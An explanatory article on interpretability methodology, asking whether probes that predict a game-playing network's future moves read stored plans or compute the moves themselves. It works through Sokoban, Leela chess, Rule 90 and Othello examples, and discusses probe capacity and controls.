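# When a probe computes future moves itself instead of reading them from a network

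## What a probe for future moves is meant to show

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network contains. A network processes an input through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. To test whether the activations contain a particular fact, such as a word's part of speech or the position of a piece on a board, a researcher trains a second, usually much smaller model, called a probe, to predict the fact from them. This training changes only the probe, not the network. If the probe then predicts well on cases that were not in its training data, researchers commonly conclude that the network represents the fact.

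Researchers have also used probes to study the harder question of whether a network that picks one move at a time works out the moves that follow. Good play is not enough to show this, because a network could play well by applying many rules of thumb to the current position. A probe that recovers moves the network has not yet made seems to be better evidence, but the probe may have worked out those moves itself.

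### Predicting a position three steps ahead

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto targets. Suppose a network plays it, choosing up, down, left or right at each step, and a researcher wants to know whether the network's current activations reveal which square the player will occupy three steps later. She runs the network through many games and saves its activations at every step. After each game, she labels each set of activations with the square the player occupied three steps later. She trains the probe on most of these pairs and reports its accuracy on the rest, which she held out from training.

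Training and test positions should come from different games, and preferably from different levels. Successive positions in a game are nearly identical, so a random split would let the probe score well by memorizing. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 3,000 games of a Sokoban-playing agent and tested them on 1,000 others, from a separate collection of levels. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which a box would next leave it. Both could also predict "never", and the labels had no fixed horizon.

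These were linear probes, which only take weighted sums of activations before choosing an answer. A linear probe has one list of weights w_k for each possible answer k, and scores that answer by

ℓ_k = w_k · h + b_k

where h is the list of activations and b_k a constant. The highest score wins. The smallest probes that Bush and colleagues used read 32 activations at a single grid square and chose among five answers, which makes 160 weights.

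A nonlinear probe is usually a small multilayer network, or MLP, which takes weighted sums of the activations, sets the negative sums to zero, and takes weighted sums of the results. This matters in Sokoban, where a box next to the player blocks the way if there is a wall behind it, but not if the floor there is free. In a linear probe, the activations that mark the box and the wall add to the score independently. An MLP can make the effect of one depend on the other, so it can apply a rule of the game. Probe capacity is the range of functions a probe can learn, given its form, size, inputs and training data.

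A well-known chess result has the same shape. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the part of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero that proposes a move from a single pass over the board, without the engine's usual search. Their probe was bilinear, meaning that it scores a pair of squares by weighted products of the activations at the two. On puzzles where Leela finds a single best line, it picked out the best move two turns into the future with 92% accuracy. (They count each player's turn as one move, so this is the "third move" of the line: Leela's move, the reply, Leela's next move.)

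### Lookahead and planning

Lookahead means computing, inside the network, what will or could happen at later steps. Planning is more demanding because the network must choose an action by forming possible courses of action and evaluating their predicted consequences. A network that computed its likely next few moves but did nothing with them would be looking ahead without planning.

Bush and colleagues set three requirements for planning. The agent must form plans, which they take to be sequences of potential future actions. It must evaluate those plans by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence what it does. They looked for separate evidence for each requirement. They used probes to test whether the agent forms plans. For evaluation, they tracked how the decoded plans changed over time, and found cases where the agent began planning an appealing route, dropped it as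 infeasible and formed a longer one. For influence, they altered the plan inside the network and steered the agent's behaviour. The evidence on evaluation is qualitative and probably the weakest of the three. But they are right to test the requirements separately, because a probe's success on future moves bears on whether the agent forms plans and tells us almost nothing about whether it evaluates them or acts on them.

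Lookahead can influence a network's output without determining the move it plays. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which Leela's intermediate layers favour the winning move but its final output does not. Probes recovered the later moves of the winning line from these positions much as they do in puzzles that Leela solves. Disturbing the relevant activations also lowered the probability of the winning move, which shows that the lookahead had some effect. But late layers shifted toward safer play, and when the researchers intervened to counter that preference, the network found the solution in 71.7% of the puzzles.

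Their result also shows how much the choice of label matters. "The best move two turns ahead" and "the move that this network will make two turns ahead" are different targets. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solves, where the two targets should mostly match. In the puzzles of Sandmann and colleagues, the targets differ, so a probe that recovers the best line is recovering one that the network does not play.

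Researchers define "planning" differently. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, count a language model as planning when an internal feature points to a later word and suppressing that feature early changes the next word, changes at least one word in between, and removes the later word from the output. By this test, Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, improvised its rhyme on a couplet much like one for which Lindsey and colleagues had reported planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The test requires strong evidence that the feature influences the output, but not that the model weighed the consequences of one rhyme against another. A model that settled on a word without considering alternatives and then wrote toward it would therefore pass, though it would not meet Bush and colleagues' requirement of evaluation.

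Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it considers several possible sequences of moves, though how far it does so depends heavily on the position. An evaluation would need several such sequences to work on, but their presence is evidence only of lookahead and does not yet show that the network compares them.

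### Four explanations of a successful probe

Suppose the Sokoban probe predicts the right square in most of the held-out cases. The researcher hopes the explanation is readout, which means that the probe recovers a quantity the network has already computed and stored. Here, that quantity would be where the network was going.

Alternatively, the network may have stored only the current positions of the walls, boxes and player, and the probe computed the future moves itself. Sokoban involves no chance, and the probe can learn from its training labels how this network tends to play. A probe with enough capacity can therefore learn to work out the player's next moves from the current position. Three steps allow only 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 sequences of actions. The probe's accuracy could be just as high as if it had read the moves from the network.

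Surface regularities can also make future moves guessable without the network or the probe simulating them. On open floor, three steps can end on only 16 squares, and a player in a corridor mostly keeps walking. Real datasets contain many such shortcuts. In the Sokoban data of Bush and colleagues, the agent never again visits a large share of the squares, so a probe that always answered "never" would look accurate. They instead reported macro F1, a score that weights each possible answer equally, however rare it is. In the chess puzzles of Jenner and colleagues, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move 83% of the time, compared with 47% before they filtered the puzzles for difficulty. A probe for the reply could therefore do well by naming the first move's square.

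The remaining possibility is that the network chose its next move without considering what would follow, because the position resembles others in which that move was good. The probe can then read that move from the activations and use it to predict later ones. In Sokoban, knowing the first of three steps cuts the number of reachable squares from 16 to nine. In chess, knowing the first move can help more, since a sacrifice often forces the recapture, and the recapture often makes the next move obvious.

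Of the four explanations, only a computed and stored future supports a claim of planning, and it supports only the part about forming plans. A stored present shows that the network keeps track of the board, not that it plans. Guessable futures are a property of the game and the dataset. A settled output shows that the network has selected a move, which it must do whether or not it plans. The explanations can also mix, with the probe reading out the future in some positions and guessing it in others, and a single accuracy figure does not separate them. Jenner and colleagues therefore did not rely on the 92% alone. They also replaced activations on the square where the third move lands, and in one middle layer this cut the probability of the right first move by as much as a fall from 50% to 13%. That experiment uses no probe, so a probe's own simulation cannot explain the effect.

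### Thermometers and craftspeople

The suspicion that a probe might compute an answer itself, instead of reading it from the network, is nearly as old as probing. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network to take readings without disturbing it. Each probe measured how well a linear classifier could separate the classes of images at a given layer. In ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% on the raw image to 31% at the last block.

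At first sight this is odd, because a layer cannot add information about the image. If a layer Z receives everything it has from an earlier layer Y, which in turn receives everything from the input X, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I stands for mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Deeper layers hold less, if anything, and yet the probes do better on them. Alain and Bengio illustrate the reason with a photograph of a lion beside a dump of raw computer code for a lion picture. The dump holds more information, and only the photograph would help anyone who had to run. What training improves is the form of the information.

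If the game is deterministic and the network always responds to the same board in the same way, the current board already determines where the network will be in three steps. Any layer that preserves the board therefore contains information about future moves, so the useful question is what form that information takes.

Alain and Bengio used linear probes and warned that a probe with too many inputs could overfit so badly that its results would be meaningless. Later researchers often used MLPs, which was reasonable because a network may store information nonlinearly. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed thinking of probes as craftspeople rather than thermometers, because their results depend on their own skill as well as on the materials. They pointed out that if the activations preserve all the information in the input, a sufficiently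 expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. They supported this argument with control tasks, whose answers are random, so only the probe itself could have learned them.

Philosophers of mind had already debated a similar question, what it takes for a mind to represent something explicitly. Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, argued that our common intuitions about this come from words on a page, which have a definite place and meaning, and that these intuitions are poor guides to what happens inside a mind or machine. On his account, explicitness depends on how quickly a system can get at the information and use it. A chess diagram determines the winning move as completely as a printed solution does, but the reader has to do far more work to find it. Kirsh's criterion was roughly that the system can extract explicit information in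 constant time. Any probe of fixed size, including an MLP, does the same amount of work on every input, so his account gives testers a scale for comparing probes but leaves them to decide how much work is too much.

Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, objected that accounts of this type confuse what is accessible with what is present, since a system may be able to reach information that it is not using. This objection has some force against probes too, because how easily information can be extracted depends on what is extracting it. For a claim about planning, what matters is how easily the rest of the network can extract it. A linear probe may easily find the next three moves in activations that no later layer uses.

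A careful tester starts by writing down the exact target (this network's move or the best move, and how many steps ahead) and setting aside whole games for the final test. The tester then trains the smallest plausible probe, usually a linear one on a few activations, and runs controls that show how well the same probe does without the network's help. If the small probe fails and a larger one succeeds, the tester doesn't report the best score, but either raises capacity in steps and plots the accuracy at each, or measures how much usable information the activations give to predictors of a stated size. The tester then keeps the probe fixed and changes the network to see whether the result depends on the network's computation. Calling the result "planning" requires separate evidence that the network evaluates the futures it stores and that changing them changes what it does.

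## Why a strong probe can succeed on a network that never looks ahead

The argument that a probe can succeed on a network that never looks ahead has three premises. Let s be the current state of the game, such as the positions of the walls, boxes and player in Sokoban, and h the network's activations.

1. The future is a function of the present state. The rules turn a state and a move into the next state, T(s, a). The network turns a state into a move, a = π(s), and researchers call π its policy. Together they give one function for a full step of play, F(s) = T(s, π(s)). Applying F k times gives the state k steps ahead, F^k(s).
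2. The activations preserve the present state, so some function g recovers s from h.
3. The probe can learn the combined function, F^k(g(h)), from its training data.

If all three premises hold, the probe can predict future moves perfectly, even if the network never looks ahead. In real networks each premise holds only to some degree, but all three hold exactly in a small example.

### A network that only copies its input

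Rule 90 is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1 and all change together by a fixed rule. Each cell's new value is the exclusive or (XOR) of its two neighbours, which is 1 if exactly one neighbour is 1 and 0 otherwise. This example uses sixteen cells in a ring, so the last is next to the first, and each cell starts with a random bit. The "network" copies its input, so its activations are the same sixteen bits. The example has no moves to choose, so the probe instead predicts the value of cell i four steps ahead.

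Write x_i for the present value of cell i and ⊕ for XOR. After one step, cell i holds x_{i−1} ⊕ x_{i+1}. After two steps it holds

(x_{i−2} ⊕ x_i) ⊕ (x_i ⊕ x_{i+2}) = x_{i−2} ⊕ x_{i+2}

because a bit XORed with itself gives 0. Two steps of the rule therefore amount to one step with neighbours two cells away. By the same cancellation, four steps amount to one step with neighbours four cells away, and the target is x_{i−4} ⊕ x_{i+4}.

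Call those two cells a and b. Write ReLU for the step in which an MLP sets negative sums to zero and leaves the others alone. With two hidden units the MLP can compute

ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1)

If both cells are 0, this gives 0. If only one is 1, it gives 1 − 0 = 1. If both are 1, it gives 2 − 2 = 0. This is XOR, so the probe predicts four steps ahead with 100% accuracy even though the network has computed nothing.

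Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, does no better than chance on the same activations. Suppose it trains on all 65,536 possible configurations. With all weights at zero, the probe gives every configuration a probability of one half. The slope of the training loss with respect to the weight on cell j is then the average of (½ − y)x_j, which is zero because the target y is 1 in half of the cases whatever the value of cell j. The loss is convex, so a point where every slope is zero is a minimum, and no other weights fit better.

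A linear rule chosen for accuracy instead of training loss could do better. A rule that outputs 1 whenever a + b is at least 1 is right in three of the four cases, or 75%. No linear rule gets all four right. A rule that outputs 1 when ua + vb + c > 0 is right when exactly one cell is 1 only if u + c > 0 and v + c > 0, which add up to u + v + 2c > 0. It is right when the cells match only if c ≤ 0 and u + v + c ≤ 0, which add up to u + v + 2c ≤ 0, a contradiction. The other fourteen cells don't help, because they only shift c.

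Now compare a second network that really does simulate four steps and stores the results alongside the input. A linear probe scores 100% on this network and fails on the copying one. The MLP scores 100% on both, so its accuracy gives a tester no way to tell which network she has. (Linear probes are not a complete remedy, since some simulations need only weighted sums. Nor is counting the information in bits, since the copied input already determines the target completely.)

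The example also shows that the number of steps ahead is a poor guide to how much work the probe must do. The target is always the parity of some set of present cells, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The size of the set rises and falls:

| Steps ahead | Cells that determine cell i | Number of cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | i ± 1 | 2 |
| 2 | i ± 2 | 2 |
| 3 | i ± 1, i ± 3 | 4 |
| 4 | i ± 4 | 2 |
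| 5 | i ± 3, i ± 5 | 4 |
| 6 | i ± 2, i ± 6 | 4 |
| 7 | i ± 1, i ± 3, i ± 5, i ± 7 | 8 |
| 8 | none | 0 |

Predicting four steps ahead is easier than predicting three, and predicting eight is trivial. On a ring of sixteen cells, the cell eight places to the left is also the cell eight places to the right, so its value cancels out. Every cell is therefore 0 after eight steps, whatever the starting bits, and a probe that always answers 0 is always correct.

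A ReLU probe can compute the parity of n cells from their sum S with n hidden units:

ReLU(S) − 2 ReLU(S − 1) + 2 ReLU(S − 2) − … ± 2 ReLU(S − n + 1)

As S grows, the output rises to 1, falls to 0 and rises again, so it is 1 at every odd sum and 0 at every even one. Even the hardest horizon in the table therefore needs only eight units. But the right weights are hard to find. There are 120 ways to pick two cells out of sixteen and 12,870 ways to pick eight, and any seven of the right eight cells give no information about the parity. Finding only some of the cells therefore doesn't improve the probe's predictions, and a probe with ample capacity may still fail to learn the function from a modest dataset.

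### Chance and hidden information

The first premise holds exactly for Rule 90, but it can fail to hold exactly in Sokoban if the agent samples its moves at random, and in other games that have dice or hidden cards. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) trained predictors for the next five actions of several Sokoban agents, which always took their most probable action. In one variant, each action had a 25% chance of being cancelled, so the chance that five actions in a row went through was 0.75^5, or about 24%.

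Random action failures lower the best possible score because no probe can predict which actions will fail. They also lower the score of a probe that reads out a stored plan, since the network can't predict the failures either. A lower score therefore doesn't help distinguish readout from simulation. The present state still determines the probability of each possible future, and a probe can learn to predict the most likely one, so the same argument applies to probabilities as to a certain future.

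Hidden information complicates the comparison with the input. In another variant, Chung and colleagues displayed the player at a random position within one step of its true location, so a single screen no longer determined what would happen. A network with memory can combine several screens into a better estimate of where the player is. That alone could let a probe on its activations beat a probe on the current screen, which would be evidence of memory rather than lookahead. For such a network, the "present state" in the first premise has to include whatever the network has stored from earlier screens, and a fair comparison on the input has to include those screens too.

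### Do the activations preserve the state?

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) supports the second premise for standard transformers, the design behind most language models. It proves that, with probability one, the map from a prompt to the final activations at its last token (a word or piece of a word) is injective, meaning that different prompts always give different activations, so no information about the prompt is lost. The theorem covers models that start from ordinary random weights and train for any finite number of gradient steps of size below one. The result holds even though many operations inside a network discard information. A ReLU turns every negative number into the same zero, and transformers rescale their activations, which can make different lists of numbers identical.

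The proof treats the distance between two prompts' activations as a function of the model's weights. If the model's components are real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, which random weights have no chance of landing on. The proof rules out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different activations. A gradient step cannot map a region with volume into a set without volume, so training preserves this result. Because the vocabulary and the prompt length are finite, there are finitely many pairs of prompts, and the result holds for all of them at once. Exceptions have to be constructed deliberately, for example by giving two tokens exactly the same input vector.

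Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions directly, by comparing the activations for 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, in several models. They found no identical pairs, but some were close. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last.

This doesn't imply that a trained probe can recover the prompt. SIPIT, the paper's own recovery method, is not a probe. It recovers the prompt from left to right by running the model on the tokens already recovered plus a candidate next token, and accepts the candidate if the activations match. On GPT-2 Small, an early open model from OpenAI, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without an error, in 28 seconds on average. It needs the model's weights and the activations at every position of a layer. Recovery from the last position alone is possible in principle, but the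 paper leaves an efficient method to future work. Earlier researchers trained separate models to reconstruct text from a language model's outputs, but those reconstructions are generally approximate.

"Recoverable in principle" means that a function g exists, and "recoverable by a trained probe" means that a model of limited size can find a good enough g from limited examples. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) uses a similar practical standard, under which a model counts as invertible if someone can actually find the inverse. The third premise requires the practical standard. A gap of 0.001 may be enough for a procedure that can recompute the activations for every candidate but too small to be useful to an MLP trained on a few thousand examples.

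The theorem also covers only language models of one design, not the convolutional recurrent agent that Bush and colleagues probed. A tester who works on a game-playing network should therefore check the premise by probing for the present position. The premise is probably safest in early layers, because a late layer might keep little more than the chosen move. If a probe on a late layer could no longer find the boxes but still predicted where the player would be in five steps, simulation from the board would be a poor explanation of the probe's success.

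### Can the probe learn the function?

The argument so far shows that a suitable function exists. Whether a probe learns it depends on the probe's capacity and training data, and results from Chung and colleagues give some idea of how demanding this is. Their predictor was much larger than most probes, with a convolutional encoder for the board followed by a three-layer transformer. They counted a prediction as correct only if all five actions were right. One of their agents was MuZero, which searches through a learned model of the game before each move. The predictor was right about 40% of the time after 50,000 training examples when it received only the current board and action. When it also received the line of play that MuZero's search had visited most, it was right 87% of the time.

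A tester can't assume that a probe could have simulated the future just because the future was computable. The board and the agent's fixed policy determine MuZero's next five actions, but a large predictor trained on tens of thousands of examples got them right only 40% of the time. MuZero is a hard case, since it ran 100 simulations before each move and a predictor that works from the board has to imitate their outcome.

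Their results for two other agents are closer to the usual probing situation. One uses DRC, the recurrent design that Bush and colleagues later studied. The other is trained with the IMPALA method, and Chung and colleagues class it as non-planning. For both agents, actions were moderately easier to predict with access to the internal activations. Chung and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain plans, or may encode the current board in a form that is easier to learn from. If the IMPALA agent does not plan, its whole gain must come from the easier encoding, and much of the DRC agent's gain could too. But the non-planning label is based on how such agents learn and behave, not on an inspection of what this one computes.

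In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied alignment maps, which translate a network's activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm. A researcher can then swap those variables between inputs and see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm fits any network that solves the task. In experiments, nonlinear maps also reached near-perfect scores on language models that could not do the task, including models with random weights.

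The theorem, however, again proves only that the map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data. The task in these experiments was to work out which of two named people receives something. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested on different sets of names, the learned map failed on the new ones. A probe that has memorized features of its training cases may fail in the same way, but one that has learned the rules of a game may still succeed on new levels. Good performance on new levels therefore doesn't rule out simulation by the probe.

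### What the probe would have to simulate

Simulation by the probe is much more plausible for some targets than for others. Some targets involve only the environment, such as a future cell in Rule 90 or the square where a Sokoban player would end up after a given sequence of actions. To predict them, the probe has to apply the rules k times, which can take little computation with shortcuts like the XOR cancellation. Success on these targets is the easiest to explain by the probe's own computation, and it has little to do with the network's choices.

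To predict the network's own later moves, a probe also needs the network's policy. At each step, it must work out which move the network would choose and how that move would change the position under the rules. Simulating k steps exactly takes about as much computation as running the network k times, which is too much for a small probe. But an approximation can be enough if the network is predictable in ordinary positions, and the first move takes almost no computation if the activations already contain the network's choice. The labels that Bush and colleagues used are harder to predict this way because they have no fixed horizon, so the probe would need to simulate the agent to the end of the episode.

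Chung and colleagues did this kind of simulation explicitly. They trained a model of the Sokoban environment, ran the DRC and IMPALA agents inside it for five steps, and gave the result to the predictor. The predictor then predicted these agents' behaviour better than predictors that read explicit plans did for MuZero and a second planning agent. This compares different agents, but it does show that someone who can simulate both the rules and the policy doesn't need a plan stored in the network.

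To compute optimal moves, the probe has to search for the line of play that works best. With four actions per step, there are 4^10, or about a million, sequences of ten actions. Many of these lead to the same position, which makes an efficient search shorter, but the amount of computation still tends to grow quickly with depth. This ordering of the targets is only a tendency, since a forced win in chess may be easier to find than the next move of an erratic player.

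### Sokoban is hard in general but often easy to guess

A small probe probably can't solve every Sokoban level. *Sokoban is PSPACE-complete* (Culberson, 1997) shows how to build a level that imitates any computer with a fixed amount of memory, so that the level has a solution exactly when the computer halts and accepts its input. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class. If probes whose size grew only polynomially with the grid could solve every level, then polynomial-size circuits would exist for every problem in PSPACE, which few complexity theorists believe.

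On the usual assumptions, this result rules out a small general solver, but it has very little bearing on the probes researchers train. It concerns the hardest levels on ever larger grids, whereas Bush and colleagues used eight-by-eight grids with four boxes. Culberson remarks that most of his constructions are "not much like those in the popular games". Their boxes never move more than a push or two from their final squares and serve mainly to restrict where the player can go. The result is also about solving levels, whereas a probe predicts the moves of a particular network. Computing a fixed network's next five moves takes about five runs of that network, however hard the level is.

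Good guesses can solve many ordinary Sokoban levels. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained several kinds of network on Sokoban and tested them on new levels from the standard unfiltered set. DRC solved 99%, a ResNet 96% and a plain convolutional network 92%. The last two do a fixed amount of computation per move and keep no memory between moves. Performance falls on harder levels, which Guez and colleagues selected by discarding levels an agent could solve. A different ResNet, in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), solved 59.9% of a sample of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels.

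A fixed amount of computation is therefore enough to choose good moves on most ordinary levels, and in principle a probe could do the same. These networks were far larger than a typical probe and trained for up to a billion steps, so their success doesn't show that a small MLP could match them. They may also do more than guess, since the 2024 paper reports signs of a plan in its ResNet that improves from layer to layer. Given these results, the general difficulty of Sokoban doesn't rule out that a large probe has worked out the moves itself. A tester who wants to make simulation harder would do better to use the medium and hard levels.

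### What remains open

The argument takes away a reason to believe that a network plans, but it gives no reason to believe that the network doesn't. Bayes' rule makes this exact. A probe's score multiplies the odds of lookahead by

P(score | lookahead) / P(score | no lookahead)

The MLP probe scores 100% on both Rule 90 networks, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the tester's odds don't change. The same problem arises with MuZero, which plans by construction, because a strong enough probe could in principle predict its moves from the board alone. The ratio rises above 1 only to the extent that the probe would have done worse on a network without lookahead.

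## Choosing how much the probe can compute

A tester can make a probe's success better evidence of lookahead by limiting what the probe can compute. She first chooses the kind of formula the probe fits, then settings such as the number of hidden units. But a probe that is too weak to simulate the game may also be too weak to read what the network has stored.

### Probe forms, from weakest to strongest

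The weakest form involves no trained model at all. The tester picks a single activation h_j and predicts that an event will happen whenever

h_j > τ

for some threshold τ. This form can't simulate anything, because it never combines two pieces of information. If one number inside the network rises whenever the player is going to step right later, the network has worked out that number itself, though perhaps only by a rule of thumb.

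A linear probe scores each answer k as ℓ_k = w_k · h + b_k, and it can apply more of a game's rules than one might expect. Suppose the activations mark walls and boxes with 0s and 1s, and a Sokoban player on a known square tries to step right. Write wall₁ and box₁ for the contents of the next square, and wall₂ and box₂ for the square beyond it. The player can move exactly when

2·wall₁ + box₁ + wall₂ + box₂ < 2

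because a wall stops the player by itself, while a box does so only if there is something behind it. This is a weighted sum with a threshold, so a linear probe can learn it.

The linear probe fails once the player's position can vary. Suppose the target is whether the player will be on square q after trying to step right. If the player is just left of q and has to push a box off q, a wall just right of q makes the answer "no". If the player is already on q, the same wall keeps the player there and makes the answer "yes". A linear probe has only one weight for that wall, which can't be both negative and positive.

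A bilinear probe multiplies activations from two positions. The one that Jenner and colleagues trained on Leela starts from the square t where Leela's chosen move lands, and gives each square y a probability of being where the third move lands:

P(y | t) = softmax_y(h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t + c)

Here h_y and h_t are the activations at the two squares, U and V are learned matrices, c is a constant, and softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The formula has the same form as an attention score, which sets how much information a transformer moves from one position to another. Jenner and colleagues chose it because one of Leela's attention heads often linked these two squares. U and V each have 32 × 768 entries, so the probe has about 49,000 weights, compared with 160 for the smallest Sokoban probe.

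A bilinear probe can multiply two cells together, which a linear probe can't. If the Rule 90 cells hold −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, the XOR of cells a and b is −ab. A bilinear probe that reads the cells four places to either side can therefore predict a cell four steps ahead perfectly, but it can't predict three steps ahead, because the cell's value then depends on the product of four cells.

An MLP with one hidden layer, in the notation of Hewitt and Liang, computes

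softmax(W₂ ReLU(W₁ h))

and one with two hidden layers computes softmax(W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁ h))). With enough hidden units, a single layer can compute any function of a list of bits. For each configuration, one unit can output 1 on that configuration and 0 on all others, which turns the probe into a lookup table. But n bits have 2ⁿ configurations, so a small probe on a real board has to exploit regularities instead. Extra layers help with simulation because the probe can work out one step in one layer and use the result in the next. With a single hidden layer it has to fold all the steps into one formula.

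Probes also differ in how many positions they see. A convolutional probe uses the same weights at every square of the board and reads a window around it. The linear version is

ℓ_k(x, y) = b_k + Σ w_k(i, j) · h(x + i, y + j)

where the sum runs over the offsets (i, j) in the window. An attention probe lets the activations themselves determine which positions matter:

output = W Σ α_i h_i, with α_i = softmax_i(q · h_i)

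If the learned weights q respond to the activations that mark the player, the probe can find the player anywhere on the board and read what is stored there. Several such layers with MLPs between them form a transformer, like the large predictor that Chung and colleagues trained. Some researchers use a whole language model as the probe. At that size, little except the amount of training data stops the probe from simulating several steps of a simple game.

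### Linear probes can also predict the future

It is tempting to treat a linear probe's success as proof of readout. But in some systems the future is a weighted sum of the present, and a linear probe can then forecast as well as any other. Suppose the state evolves as

s(t+1) = A s(t)

for a fixed matrix A. Then s(t+k) = Aᵏ s(t), so a linear probe that can recover the present state can recover the state k steps later by learning different weights.

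Suppose a point rotates around the origin by 15 degrees at each step. One step moves it from (x, y) to about (0.97x − 0.26y, 0.26x + 0.97y). Six steps rotate it by 90 degrees, which moves it from (x, y) to (−y, x). Even if the network stores only x and y, a linear probe can predict the position six steps ahead perfectly by swapping the two numbers and changing one sign. This probe's weights are simpler than those of a probe that predicts a single step.

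Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) built a world of this type, called Rayworld, in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*. Two discs move at constant velocity, and a transformer learns to predict the next frame, a row of 128 pixels. The state is eight numbers, the positions and velocities of the discs. Linear probes recovered the present state with an R² of 0.872, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The researchers did not probe for future positions, but anyone could make their probe forecast k frames ahead by adding k times the decoded velocity to the decoded position. This would also multiply the velocity error by k, so forecasts would get worse the further ahead they went. A tester could easily mistake this decline for the limit of the network's own lookahead.

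Their experiments on Othello include a case where a linear probe did not need the network at all. In the normal game, a move flips the opponent's tokens that it encloses. In one of their variants, tokens never flip, so each token's owner is simply whoever placed it, and the board is a weighted sum of the moves so far. A linear probe recovered the board from the bare list of moves as well as from the trained network, with a skill score of 0.988 in both cases. (The score is 0 for always guessing a square's most common contents and 1 for a perfect probe.)

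A linear probe can also compute the answer itself if the network uses one-hot encoding, with one activation for each possible state and only the current state's activation set to 1. For any function f of the state, however complicated, the probe can output f(s) by giving the activation for state s the weight f(s). With 65,536 activations, one for each configuration of the Rule 90 ring, a linear probe predicts every horizon perfectly on the configurations it was trained on, although it failed when the same configurations were written as sixteen bits. The probe has memorized a table, and testing it on configurations held out of training reveals this, because it does no better than chance on them. This test is less effective when the network one-hot encodes something small, such as the shape of the corridor around the player, because the same shapes recur in new levels.

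A network may also store probabilities for states that it can't observe. Suppose a hidden switch is either on or off and changes with probability 0.1 at each step, and the network stores the probability p that the switch is on now. After one step, the probability is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p. After k steps it is

0.5 + 0.8ᵏ(p − 0.5)

which is linear in p for every k. The same holds for any number of hidden states, as long as the chances of moving between them are fixed. If M is the matrix of those chances, and p is now the list of probabilities, the forecast for step k is pMᵏ. A linear probe can therefore produce forecasts at every horizon from a network that only keeps track of what is probably true now.

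### What weak probes miss

Even linear probes can forecast, which is a reason to choose the weakest probe available, but networks can store some information in ways that a weak probe can't read. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed DIAMOND, a model that generates frames of Atari games, for the current position of the ball in Breakout. At one of the model's later stages, a linear probe had an R² of −0.27, while an MLP probe reached 0.91. A tester using only the linear probe would have wrongly concluded that this stage no longer encoded the ball's position.

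Zhang thinks the stage encodes the ball's position nonlinearly, through connections that skip the middle of the network. But those connections carry detailed information from earlier stages, so the MLP may instead have located the ball itself in something close to a copy of the screen. An R² below zero also suggests that the linear probe overfitted, since a well-regularized probe could have predicted the average. The result shows that weak probes can miss information, but not how much of the computation the MLP did.

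Sometimes a change of label makes the larger probe unnecessary. Othello-GPT is a transformer that learned to predict legal Othello moves from lists of earlier moves. In 2023, Li and colleagues used MLP probes to recover the board from its activations. Nanda and colleagues then found that a linear probe was enough if the labels marked each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. The network stores a disc's owner in linear form, but the disc's colour is the XOR of its owner and whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't compute. Before adding hidden units, a tester whose linear probe fails should therefore consider whether the network might use different categories.

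### Settings that limit a probe

Within a given form, several settings change what the probe can learn.

| Setting | What it limits | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden size | The number of weighted sums an MLP can form and cut off at zero | Any simulation that needs few of them, such as XOR with two |
| Rank | The number of directions in the activations that the probe can use | Forecasts of small linear systems, such as the rotation with rank 2 |
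| L2 penalty (weight decay) | The size of the weights | Computations on strong, clear signals |
| L1 penalty | The number of activations with a nonzero weight | Computations on a few activations |
| Training examples | How complicated a rule the probe can find | Rules that are simple in the probe's form |
| Visible positions | Which squares the probe can combine | Use of anything the network has already brought to those squares |

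How much a probe can compute with a given number of hidden units depends heavily on the task. Brodjian and colleagues gave the same MLP, with 128 hidden units, the raw inputs of their models. In Rayworld its R² for the present state was 0.885, compared with 0.305 for a linear probe. In standard Othello its skill score was 0.809, hardly better than the linear probe's 0.792, while linear probes on the trained network reached 0.975. The probe could therefore do most of the network's computation in Rayworld but was far too weak to do so in Othello, probably because each flip depends on earlier flips, so the MLP would have to replay the game.

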